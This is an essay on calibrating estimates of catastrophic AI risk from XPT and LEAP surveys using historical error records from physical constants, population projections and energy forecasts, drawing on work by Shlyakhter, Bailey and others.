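# Choosing a historical error record to calibrate estimates of unprecedented AI risks

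## What is an error record, and why apply one to AI risk estimates?

An error record is a collection of past estimates, each listed with its stated uncertainty and the answer that later became known. Analysts use such records to correct new estimates for overconfidence. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so the truth falls outside them more often than their stated uncertainty implies. An analyst who knows how often past ranges missed the truth, and by how much, can widen a new range to compensate.

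Estimates of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) have no error record of their own. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that AI kills a large share of humanity or permanently takes away its control over its future. Many people have put a probability on such an outcome, but no such outcome has occurred, and many of the forecasts run to 2050 or 2100, so nobody knows how accurate these probabilities are. Anyone who wants to correct them using past errors has to borrow the errors from another subject, such as physics, demography, or the forecasting of wars and elections.

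### How far apart the estimates lie

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October, 169 people forecast nuclear, biological and AI catastrophes, argued in teams and wrote out their reasons, with bonuses for persuading others. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and the rest were superforecasters, people chosen for high accuracy in earlier, mostly geopolitical, forecasting tournaments. One question asked for the probability that AI would wipe out humanity, or cut it to fewer than 5,000 people, by 2100. The median AI expert answered 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute. The AI experts also disagreed widely among themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the middle half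 of the experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after months of argument, neither group had materially changed the other's views. Their preferred explanation is that people look for confirming evidence when the prospect of embarrassing feedback is more distant. They note that this fits the pattern of forecasts, since the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where they could soon have been proved wrong.

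The Forecasting Research Institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys experts from industry, academia and policy every month. The panel had 339 experts when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described it. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and kept the XPT's definition of a catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It asked for probabilities under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results.

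Median probability of an AI catastrophe on that definition:

| Group | by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The LEAP experts reach 10% only if progress is rapid, whereas the AI experts of 2022 gave 12% unconditionally. The same wave included a question about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this 70%, higher than the median expert's 62% and the general public's 35%. These are different people from those of 2022, answering a different question, but it would still be rash to conclude from the XPT that superforecasters' estimates are generally too low and to raise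 them all.

Figures from other surveys vary even more, partly because the surveys ask about different things. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) summarises the answers of 1,321 AI researchers on extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from each of 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk considered, but a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. Some of the most public estimates give even less detail. *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) reports the opinion of one employee of an AI company,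 who gave only a lower bound.

The wording of the question can also change estimates greatly. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to a test on the general public in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An Institute employee replied, in a personal capacity, that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible to this effect. That seems likely, but an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be large.

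### What it means for a range to be too narrow

The mass of the electron is a case where the answer did arrive. In 1961 the recommended value was 0.510976 MeV/c² (a unit physicists use for the masses of particles), with a standard error of 0.000007. If errors follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, the truth lies within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate 95% of the time. The 1961 figures therefore implied a 95% range of about 0.510962 to 0.510990. This is a stated range, meaning a low and a high value with a stated or implied chance that the truth lies between them. By 1990 the accepted value was 0.51099906, which is above that range.

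Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, measures a miss like this by its normalized deviation: the gap between the old estimate and the later accepted value, divided by the uncertainty stated at the time. In symbols,

x = (a − A) / Δ

where A is the old estimate, Δ its stated standard error and a the later value. For the electron, x comes to 0.000023 / 0.000007, or about 3.3. On the bell curve a miss that large, in either direction, should turn up about once in a thousand measurements.

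The 1961 value was wrong by less than one part in 20,000, which would be excellent in most fields, but its stated uncertainty was too small. Dividing the error by the stated uncertainty removes the units and scale of the quantity being measured, so errors in an electron's mass can be compared with errors in a country's population.

A single miss proves little, so analysts look at the surprise rate, which is the share of true values in a record that fell outside the stated ranges. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so 95% ranges should have a surprise rate of 5%. Someone whose 95% ranges have a surprise rate of 25% is badly calibrated, even if their central values were close to the true ones.

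One repair is to multiply the width of stated ranges by a widening factor, the number needed to make them contain the true value as often as forecasters claimed. If a record holds 100 estimates, and the ranges must extend 4 standard errors on either side, instead of 1.96, to contain 95 of the true values, the widening factor is about 2. The other repair is to shift the central estimate up or down without changing the width of the range. A shift suits a record whose misses fall mostly on one side. If forecasters keep naming dates that turn out too late, moving the date earlier corrects the error better than widening the range around it.

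### Shlyakhter's procedure

Alexander Shlyakhter, a Harvard physicist who worked on environmental risk, turned the widening repair into a routine with three steps.

1. Collect old measurements or projections that came with uncertainty estimates, pair each with its later outcome, and compute x for every pair. Forecasters often give only a low, a middle and a high figure with no probability attached. Shlyakhter assumed that they meant a 68% chance and took half the width of the range as Δ. The assumption is lenient: had he supposed that they meant 90%, their misses would have looked worse.

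2. Plot how often the misses exceed each size, and find the curve that fits. His curves come from a simple model of overconfidence. The central estimate is unbiased, but the real standard error is t times the stated one, where t varies from case to case and never falls below 1. Above 1, the likelihood of t drops off like half a bell curve of width u. At u = 0 all the error bars are right and the misses follow the normal distribution. As u grows, big misses become far more common. For u of at least 1 and misses of at least 3 standard errors, the chance of a miss larger than x is roughly exp(−|x| / (0.7u + 0.6)).

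3. Stretch the new range to match the fitted u. At u = 1, a 95% range has to reach 3.8 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, a widening factor of about 1.9.

The procedure can widen a range but never shift it, because the model assumes that the central estimate is unbiased. His own data were not perfectly symmetrical, and fitting the positive and negative errors separately gave a better match, but he kept the one-parameter version for simplicity. He also wanted analysts to apply the factor openly, as the last step after a standard uncertainty analysis, so that anyone who disagreed with it could remove it.

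Shlyakhter acknowledges that the available historical data are usually only partly relevant, and that the analyst has to take u from the data set that "most closely resembles the data in question." He gives no test of resemblance, but the choice matters because he found a u of about 1 for physical measurements and 3 or more for population and energy projections. His own worked example, the cancer risk to children who swallow soil containing benzene, leaves the choice open. A u of 1 would be enough if the inputs err like laboratory measurements, but a higher value is necessary if lifetime exposure estimates err like projections. An AI risk estimate is much less like any of these data sets than the benzene estimate is.

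### Classes of events and classes of estimates

A reference class is a set of past cases that an analyst treats as similar enough to a new case to inform its probability. In most arguments about AI risk, the cases are events. The analyst counts how often events like an AI catastrophe have occurred, which gives a base rate. Freitas Groff (2023) did this with several classes in *AI Reference Classes* and got starting probabilities for AI-caused human extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method because they consider the usual candidates, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, uninformative about superintelligent AI.

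An error record is a class of estimates, which can be about entirely different things. For example, the people who determined the electron's mass in 1961 may have allowed too little for errors they did not suspect, as today's AI forecasters may be doing. If so, the size of their oversight is evidence about the size of ours. The estimates in the record should resemble AI risk estimates in who makes them, what method they use, how far ahead they look, and whether the estimators ever find out that they were wrong. No AI catastrophe has happened, so the class of comparable events is empty or nearly so, but that alone doesn't rule out finding comparable estimates.

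It does not provide a suitable reference class either. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who evaluate forecasts face the reference class problem as much as the people who make them do. Their example is a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, with no evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this forecast, because skill at predicting elections is no reason to expect skill at predicting alien landings. The XPT has a milder version of this problem. Hadshar notes that superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range geopolitical and economic questions, and that there is limited evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects or distant dates.

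The alien example shows that a good track record may not transfer. But a widening factor depends on a weaker assumption, that people are about as overconfident on unfamiliar ground as on familiar ground, or more so. That is easier to believe than that they are equally skilled on both, but it still needs to be justified for each record.

### A range for a quantity and a probability for an event

Shlyakhter's formula subtracts the estimate from the true value, which will eventually be known for some AI forecasts. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime in 2025. The median expert in the LEAP survey expected $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. If a bell curve describes that uncertainty, its standard deviation is about $34 billion. If progress is rapid and the FBI reports $150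 billion for 2031, the normalized deviation will be about 2.3, and the forecast can be added to an error record like any other.

An estimated 3% chance of extinction by 2100 can't later be compared with a true value. Extinction will either happen or not, and no measurement will ever show that the right probability was 1% or 8% instead, so there is nothing to put in the formula for a. Such probabilities can still be calibrated, but only as a batch. If an estimator is well calibrated, about three in a hundred of the events they put at 3% will occur.

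This is easy to miss because AI risk figures often come with what looks like a stated range. The XPT's 0.25% to 12% is a spread of opinion between AI experts, and it would be just as wide if each expert were completely certain of their own estimate. Statistical intervals around a group's median mislead in the opposite direction. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement said the intervals for total extinction risk by 2100 seemed narrow, with upper ends only two to five times the lower ends. Another replied that the intervals concern what the median member of the group would forecast and leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty. Such intervals narrow as more people respond, even if the respondents know no more than before.

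Some estimates of the probability of catastrophe do come with ranges. Kauk asked 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, for a probability of extinction or disempowerment and a 90% interval around it. The median answer was 10%. Letting the models reason for as long as possible, rather than at a medium setting, hardly changed their estimates but raised the upper ends of the intervals by 2.7 percentage points. Kauk thinks the answers echo the models' training data, which include published expert polls, and the choices developers made in aligning the models, and are probably not independent judgments. The intervals surround a probability that nobody will ever observe, so nobody can compute a surprise rate for them.

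An analyst can still widen a probability range arithmetically. Say someone puts the risk at 3%, with a range from 1% to 10%. Doubling the distance from 3% to each end gives a lower end of −1%, which is meaningless. The usual solution is to work in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which has no floor or ceiling, and then convert back. Doubling the distances on that scale gives a range from 0.33% to about 29%. But the conversion doesn't justify the doubling. Widening factors like Shlyakhter's come from quantities whose values eventually became known. Forecasts that, like an AI risk estimate, give a probability for a yes-or-no event come mostly from tournaments on questions that closed within a year or two. The forecasts with similarly long horizons are mostly ranges for quantities such as population.

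## How far off have physical measurements been?

Physicists have stated numerical uncertainties since the nineteenth century, and later physicists have measured many of the same quantities far more precisely. This gives physics an unusually long error record. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) compares early values of particle properties and of fundamental constants, such as the speed of light and the charge of the electron, with much more accurate modern values. Much of physics depends on the fundamental constants, so able people have tried hard to get them right.

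The economist Robin Hanson reports on the blog Overcoming Bias how often the true value fell outside ranges that should have contained it 98% of the time. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% missed, when only 2% should have. In seven smaller sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share that missed ran from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. The low end means little, since one miss in a set of 14 is 7%, but a median of 14% is too high to be bad luck. Ranges that should have contained half of the true values also contained far fewer than half.

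According to a draft report by the US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP 2008), these rates look much like those in experiments with non-technical questions, where the true answer fell outside people's 98% ranges between 5% and 50% of the time.

Henrion and Fischhoff's explanation is that the experimenters overlooked systematic errors. Unlike random errors, which average out over many readings, systematic errors push every reading the same way, so repeating the measurement under the same conditions doesn't reveal them. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was off by 0.6%, or three standard errors, because he used a faulty value for the viscosity of air, and this took 15 years to come out. Agreement between experiments doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Six measurements made before 1973 of a number that describes a slight asymmetry in particle decays agreed reasonably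 well. More accurate measurements since then have differed from the earlier average by about seven standard errors, and when Henrion and Fischhoff wrote, nobody had found a fault in the earlier experiments that would explain the difference.

Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, had already described the same pattern between laboratories. Each laboratory estimated its error from a series of readings under carefully controlled conditions, but the results from two laboratories almost always differed by a large multiple of that error.

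The recommended values that expert committees publish have also jumped, and omissions are harder to excuse there than in a single experiment because the committees review all the experiments. The blog post *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* reproduces Henrion and Fischhoff's plot of the speed of light from 1875 to 1958, in which the value shifts by far more than its error bars. A dip in the 1930s and 1940s led some physicists to propose that the speed of light was changing.

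Stated uncertainties have been more reliable in some cases. Taylor and Cohen (1990), in *Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*, compared the values recommended in 1986 with newer results whose uncertainties were five to seven times smaller. The values had changed by less than twice the standard errors stated in 1986.

### What a u of about 1 means

Shlyakhter compared the earliest and most recent measurements of quantities in nuclear and particle physics. He had 79 pairs of values for the masses and lifetimes of elementary particles, 185 for the magnetic moments of excited nuclei, and 76 for neutron scattering lengths, which describe how strongly nuclei deflect slow neutrons. Between 15% and 30% of the deviations were larger than two standard errors, compared with 5% if errors followed a bell curve. About 5% were larger than four standard errors, which is about 700 times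 the share expected from a bell curve.

A u of about 1 fits all three sets. In Shlyakhter's model of overconfidence, this means that half of all stated errors are too small by a factor of at least 1.7, about a third by a factor of more than 2, and about one in twenty by a factor of more than 3. Each measurement follows a bell curve, but some of these curves are about as narrow as the physicists stated and others are much wider. Nobody knows in advance which measurements have the wide curves, so the model combines them all into one curve, which has a long tail because the wide curves supply most of the large misses.

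Shlyakhter also examined routine measurements, using about 200 pairs of soil uranium readings from a former uranium plant in Fernald, Ohio, where lawyers had asked for repeat measurements. The differences within pairs looked much like the errors in nuclear physics, and he took this as a sign that overconfidence is similar in many kinds of measurement. But he divided each difference by the standard error of the original measurement alone, which makes the evidence weaker than it looks. If the repeats were only as precise as the originals, about 16% of the differences would exceed two standard errors even if every error bar were right.

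### What Shlyakhter left out

For the physics data, he guarded against this problem by keeping only pairs in which the newer standard error was at most a quarter of the older one. That seems right, since the newer value stands in for the truth. But it limits the record to quantities that somebody later measured much more precisely.

His other rule was to drop every pair with a deviation above ten standard errors, to exclude major mistakes in the old measurement. He reports that the two rules together removed a considerable number of records, though the distribution of the rest hardly changed when he varied the cut-offs. In a companion paper, Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, he distinguishes blunders, such as copying errors, from systematic errors, and cites an estimate that gross errors make up 5–10% of routine scientific data. Setting blunders aside makes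 sense for a physicist who wants to know how well careful people judge their own precision, but not for someone correcting an AI risk estimate, because the estimate may itself contain a blunder.

In the companion paper, a formal test could not reject an exponential curve for the physical data, but only when Shlyakhter limited the data to deviations below four standard errors. Any estimate the curve gives for larger deviations is therefore extrapolation.

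### How often the very large misses happen

Estimating how often very large errors occur requires far more data and no upper limit on the size of the errors included. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured at least five times. The nuclear and particle results came from standard compilations, and the medical results came from the Cochrane collaboration's reviews of clinical trials. Bailey also included a large set of interlaboratory comparisons, in which many laboratories measure the same thing, such as the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. Bailey kept results that their authors later retracted or amended, reasoning that they were the best available when published.

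The method needs no true value. Bailey compared each measurement of a quantity with every other measurement of it and divided the difference by the two standard errors combined:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the measured values, and u₁ and u₂ are their standard errors (unrelated to Shlyakhter's u). If the standard errors are right and the measurement errors follow the bell curve, z should exceed 2 in about 5% of comparisons.

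| Field | z above 2 | z above 5 | z above 10 | 95% of differences lie below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical trials | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 4.0 |
| Seven physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 2.9% | 7.2 |
| Interlaboratory comparisons | 35% | 12% | 4.2% | 9.0 |
| Bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically never | 1.96 |

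Shlyakhter's cut-off, which dropped the largest misses, evidently did little harm to the 95% range, but it did a great deal further out. Bailey's 95% figures for particle and nuclear physics, 3.7 and 4.0 standard errors, lie on either side of the 3.8 that follows from a u of 1, though the match is partly luck because the two methods differ. Shlyakhter's approximate formula implies that about 0.05% of misses are larger than ten standard errors. Bailey found 0.4% in particle physics and 0.9% in nuclear physics, roughly ten and twenty times as many. A 99% range would extend to just under 6 standard errors on Shlyakhter's curve, but to nearly 10 in Bailey's nuclear data.

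The Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than the ordinary bell curve, fits Bailey's data best. A number ν (nu) sets how heavy the tails are, and as ν grows without limit, the distribution becomes the ordinary bell curve. For large misses, the chance of exceeding a given size falls roughly as that size to the power −ν, so at ν = 2 a miss twice as large is only four times as rare. Bailey's fitted values are 3.3 for medicine, 2.75 for particle physics, 2.0 for nuclear physics and 1.6 for the interlaboratory comparisons. One troublesome quantity can make a small record look much worse. The seven constants have a ν of 1.8, but leaving out Newton's gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure, raises it to 3.2.

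Old or careless work doesn't explain the heavy tails. The interlaboratory data were the worst, yet almost all of them were less than 16 years old, and restricting the other fields to results since 2000 mostly made no difference. Six leading national laboratories had the lightest tail, with a ν of about 10, when they measured physical standards such as length and mass, but their ν was about 2 when they measured things like the mercury in salmon.

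Bailey estimates that physicists, if anything, slightly overstated the scale of their typical errors, and that medical researchers had it about right. This conflicts with Shlyakhter's assumption that the real error is never smaller than the stated one. It also suggests that multiplying every range by the same factor is a crude correction, because a factor large enough for the tails will make the middle of the distribution too wide.

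Some of the large misses have known causes. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute reported a gravitational constant 50 standard errors from the accepted value, and its physicists took eight years to trace the error to a plausible but wrong assumption about one component. Several radioactive half-lives measured at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology disagreed with other results because a ring that held the samples had been slowly slipping for 35 years. In a comparison of laboratories' measurements of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 units when the true figure was about 31.

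Bailey attributes the general pattern to researchers having too few independent checks. Researchers look for hidden errors by repeating the work with something changed, such as the instrument or the time of day. A large hidden error usually makes the results disagree, and the researchers then correct it or widen the error bar. With only a few independent checks, some large errors go undetected. In Bailey's model, ν rises by about one with each additional independent check, so values of 2 or 3 imply that researchers have very few, however many times they repeat the work.

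### Safe error bars or precise ones?

Physicists have known about this since at least the 1960s, but they didn't simply widen their error bars. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, describes a long dispute over whether they should. The dispute goes back to Raymond Birge, an American physicist who in 1929 began combining the best measurements of each physical constant into a single recommended value.

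Birge had three results for the speed of light: 299,796, 299,790 and 299,700 kilometres per second. The lowest was incompatible with the others, given its stated error of 30. Birge discarded it instead of choosing a range wide enough to cover all three, and in effect adopted the highest, with its stated error of 4. The value accepted today, 299,792, is within that error.

For the Planck constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency, he had six results from different methods, which agreed well. He averaged them and got 6.547 ± 0.008, in the units of the time. The modern value, 6.626, differs from his by about ten times his stated error. All six methods required a value for the electron's charge, and physicists long regarded Millikan's as the most reliable, although it relied on a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. An error in the charge moves all six results in the same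 direction, so he could not detect it by comparing them. AI forecasters who have read the same few arguments may agree for a similar reason.

Peter Bender, an astrophysicist, argued at a conference in 1970 that discarding inconsistent results made the published uncertainties systematically too small. When two results conflicted and nobody knew why, he wanted a reviewer to estimate the probability that the first was wrong, that the second was wrong, and that both error bars were too narrow, then average over the three possibilities. The final range would be wider, and later work would contradict it less often.

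Barry Taylor, who had recently led a review of the constants, called expanding the errors "an admission of defeat". He thought the recommended values were the least important product of such a review, which was mainly useful for exposing mistakes and testing theories. Narrow error bars serve that purpose better than wide ones because they make a claim easier to refute. Richard Cohen and Jesse DuMond had similarly warned in 1965 that an exaggerated error bar could hide a discrepancy that pointed to new physics. Taylor did not assume that the error bars were adequate. He and two colleagues had written in 1969 that discarding the bad data left values so consistent that they seemed beyond doubt, and that such confidence was not justified.

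The same disagreement reappeared in the comments on Overcoming Bias. Hanson argued that physicists who can see their record of overconfidence and still don't widen their estimates of systematic error are choosing to be biased. Perry Metzger replied that different groups use different instruments, so probably only some of them understate their errors, and widening everyone's error bars would discard information about where the good results cluster. Another commenter suggested leaving the range unchanged and printing the method's historical surprise rate next to it.

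The surprise rates of recommended values in physics partly reflect a policy of preferring precision to safety, and an AI forecaster who has no such policy may not share that part of the error. Taylor's defence of the policy depends on somebody repeating the measurement soon and learning from any disagreement between the results. Nobody can repeat a catastrophe to check the estimate, so Bender's argument for safe ranges is much stronger for AI risk.

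### Does the record carry over to AI risk?

There are good reasons to borrow the error record of physical measurements. It contains tens of thousands of measurements, so an analyst can count misses beyond ten standard errors instead of guessing how often they occur. The uncertainties are numbers with a conventional meaning, so nobody has to assume what a forecaster meant by "high" and "low". Later, better measurements serve as the known answers, but they may share an error with the earlier ones. Bailey found that physics results published close together in time agree more than those published far apart, which suggests that expectations or common methods influence them. The real tails are therefore probably heavier than the measured ones.

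The most important similarity between physical measurements and AI risk estimates is where their errors come from. Physicists list every source of error they can think of and allow for each, and the large misses come mainly from sources missing from the list or from mistakes about those on it. Someone who estimates AI risk by listing the ways a catastrophe could happen, or be prevented, can go wrong in the same way. The comparison is also stronger because errors in vaccine trials, particle masses and chemical analyses all have heavy tails. If heavy tails had appeared only in particle physics, the cause might have been something peculiar to accelerators.

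The electron's mass has not changed since 1961, so an estimate of it from then can be wrong only because of what people failed to notice at the time. A forecast for 2100 can also be wrong because governments, companies or the technology change course after it is made. Such changes don't cause errors in physical measurements, which may be why Shlyakhter found a much higher u for population and energy projections.

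Unlike AI risk estimators, physicists also repeat one another's work and find out when they were wrong. It is less clear how much this difference matters, because the feedback is slow. Bailey estimates that precision in nuclear and particle physics doubles about every 15 years. Shlyakhter's pairs require at least a fourfold gain, which takes about 30 years. Feedback also hasn't improved calibration much. Shlyakhter found that errors in successive measurements of a free neutron's lifetime shrank over the years, but the normalized deviations did not. Physicists remained as overconfident as before because they stated smaller uncertainties as they became more accurate.

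The lack of any check before publication seems to me a more serious difference than the lack of feedback afterwards.

A physicist can repeat a measurement with a different instrument and see whether the result changes, but no comparable test exists for an estimated 3% chance of extinction. If Bailey's model applies to such estimates at all, their errors should have heavier tails because there are fewer independent checks on them.

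Most of these differences suggest that AI risk estimates miss by more than measurements do, relative to their stated uncertainty. That makes a u of 1 the minimum correction only for people who set their ranges as tightly as physicists do. Bailey points out that quantities that must lie between 0 and 1 leave less room for a large miss when the stated uncertainty is wide. A forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe between 1% and 60% has already allowed for a lot of ignorance, and the physics record gives no reason to think that this range is too narrow.

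## How far off have population, energy and technology forecasts been?

Shlyakhter's high u for projections comes from two sets of forecasts, one of national populations and one of US energy production and use. Unlike a particle's mass, these quantities can depart from their past trends after the forecaster publishes.

### Population projections for 1985

In the early 1970s the United Nations projected the 1985 populations of 164 countries, with a low, a medium and a high figure for each. Shlyakhter compared these projections with the populations reported for 1985. He took half the range between the low and high figures as the standard error. Where the medium figure was not midway between them, he instead used its distance from the low or high figure, whichever was on the same side as the reported population.

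The deviations fit a u of about 3, compared with about 1 in physics. On that curve, a 95% range has to extend about 8 standard errors to each side, compared with about 4 in physics and 2 on the bell curve. About 70% of true values lie outside the low–high range. Forecasts did only slightly better for the 37 industrialised countries in the set, which generally have better data.

The full record was worse still, because Shlyakhter again dropped every deviation above ten standard errors. He kept 114 countries in his main paper and 133 in the companion chapter, where he attributed the extreme errors in the other 31 to causes such as unexpected migration and politically motivated misreporting. The forecasts were therefore off by more than ten standard errors for between 19% and 30% of the countries, whereas a u of 3 implies less than 3%.

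The migration should have stayed in the record, because it happened and the demographers failed to foresee it. Leaving out false census returns is fair, since the projection may have been right. Anyone who borrows a u of 3 for an AI forecast is therefore using a record from which the biggest surprises have been removed.

### Energy projections for 1990

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) projects the country's energy production, consumption and prices in its *Annual Energy Outlook*. Shlyakhter took the projections for 1990 from the 1983, 1985 and 1987 editions, each of which covered about 180 parts of the energy economy. A u of 3.4 fits the deviations. They fell about equally on both sides of zero, so moving all the projections up or down would not have helped. Projections for whole sectors were no more reliable than those for their parts, even though errors in the parts should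 partly cancel.

The forecasts in the 1987 edition extended only three years ahead, compared with seven in the 1983 edition, and their errors were somewhat smaller. But the EIA had also narrowed its ranges by about as much, so the errors were as large as before relative to the stated uncertainty. Estimates of the neutron's lifetime showed the same pattern, with confidence growing as fast as accuracy. If AI forecasters behave this way too, their ranges for 2030 need to be widened by as large a factor as their ranges for 2050. However, comparing three years with seven provides weak evidence for any claim about 2100, and even the population projections extended only about 12 years ahead.

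Shlyakhter also dropped extreme cases here, those above 100 standard errors, which made up more than a quarter of each edition. Errors that large are more likely to come from ranges that were almost zero than from ordinary overconfidence. The EIA gets its low and high cases by running a model with different inputs, such as faster or slower economic growth. If coal use in some industry hardly responds to those inputs, its low and high figures will be nearly the same, however uncertain its future is. In some cases the two figures were identical, and Shlyakhter had to leave those out because there was no range to divide by.

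### What did "low" and "high" mean?

Neither the UN nor the EIA attached a probability to its low and high figures, so the 68% in Shlyakhter's procedure is his own assumption. He acknowledged that a spread between model runs doesn't formally define a standard deviation. But he argued that forecasters who publish a low and a high figure expect most of the possible outcomes to fall between them, and that readers make decisions as if a miss of several times the width of that range were improbable.

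The assumption has a large effect on u, even though the projections and the true populations stay the same. If the UN's demographers had meant only a 50% chance, their implied standard errors would be about 1.5 times as large, the normalized deviations would shrink by a third, and u would fall to roughly 1.7. If they had meant 90%, u would rise to about 5.5. The gap between physics and demography could be fairly small or enormous, depending on what the demographers meant.

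The 68% assumption makes no difference when an AI forecaster gives only a "low" and a "high", with no probability attached. About 95% of the countries that Shlyakhter kept had true populations within 8 half-ranges of the medium figure, whatever the UN meant by its range, so an analyst can correct the forecaster's range by multiplying the half-range by 8. The analyst does need the assumption if the new range comes with a probability, such as a 90% interval, because it then has to be compared with UN ranges that had none.

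The forecasters may also not have meant to give probabilities at all. In its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), the EIA describes its projections as what could happen under specific assumptions, mainly that current laws stay the same. Its main projection, the reference case, therefore assumed that tax credits for wind and solar power would expire on schedule. Congress extended them several times, and wind and solar generation grew faster than the EIA had projected. It is a bit unfair to count this error as overconfidence, since the EIA was projecting what would happen if Congress left the law unchanged.

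Most estimates of AI risk are unconditional. Someone who gives an unconditional probability of catastrophe by 2100 has to allow for whatever governments and companies will do before then, so their actions don't excuse an error. The LEAP panel's estimates, however, assume either slow or rapid progress, so the estimates for rapid progress shouldn't be scored if progress turns out to be slow.

### Did past errors predict later ones?

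Shlyakhter's group didn't check whether its widened ranges contained the right share of later outcomes. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) ran this kind of check on 18 quantities from the *Annual Energy Outlook* in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*. They used the errors up to 2002 to put ranges around the projections in the 2003 to 2014 editions, then compared those ranges with the actual outcomes.

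On average, the range between the EIA's own lowest and highest scenarios contained only 14% of actual values. A u of 3.4 would imply about 25%, so there is no sign that the forecasters had become more cautious since the 1980s.

The most successful method Kaack and colleagues tested in place of the scenarios was a bell curve centred on the EIA's reference case, with a standard deviation taken from the errors of past forecasts made equally far ahead. They scored each method on whether its ranges were both accurate and reasonably narrow, and the bell curve beat the scenarios for almost every quantity. It probably still understates the largest errors, which they acknowledge are frequent in energy forecasting.

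They also tried shifting each new projection to correct for past errors, for example lowering it by the typical past error if earlier projections of that quantity had usually been too high. This made the central forecast worse for most of the 18 quantities and clearly helped with only two, coal production and household energy use. Past errors were a useful guide to the size of errors over the next decade, but mostly not to their direction.

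That is a good reason to widen a forecast's range rather than shift it when nobody knows why past errors leaned one way. A shift is easier to justify when the cause is known and still at work. For example, the EIA notes that new laws have generally reduced the energy needed per unit of economic output. Its reference case leaves out new laws, so it usually overestimates that figure, and a reader can reasonably lower it.

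An AI risk estimate would have to take its correction from different forecasters and a different subject, and none of this evidence tests that kind of correction. Kaack and colleagues applied the EIA's own errors on natural gas to the EIA's next natural gas forecasts, and even then they had only about 30 annual editions to work with.

The EIA's latest comparison shows where many of the errors came from. US energy consumption has stayed roughly flat since the mid-2000s, while successive editions projected growth. The 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and later efficiency rules held consumption down. Better drilling techniques raised natural gas production so fast that in some years it exceeded even the scenario for abundant supply. Cheap gas then displaced coal, which declined faster than in most of the scenarios. Electricity prices and nuclear generation stayed fairly close to the projections.

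### The cost of energy technologies

Some forecasts of technology costs do include probabilities, because the experts gave explicit percentiles. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares such forecasts with the costs observed in 2019. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies studied as nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, a device that makes hydrogen from water.

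The experts had answered structured surveys in earlier years. For comparison, Meng and colleagues generated forecasts from four statistical models, using only data from before each forecast's starting date. Some models were based on Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, and others on a generalised Moore's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. No forecast extended more than ten years ahead.

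Each method gave a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the true cost nine times out of ten. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did, though some of the experts' ranges included it. The models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'.

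Nearly all the forecasts erred in the same direction, with central forecasts for 2019 higher than the actual costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policies, social pressures and markets changed the whole energy sector at once. The models could not predict this change because they extrapolate the past rate of progress.

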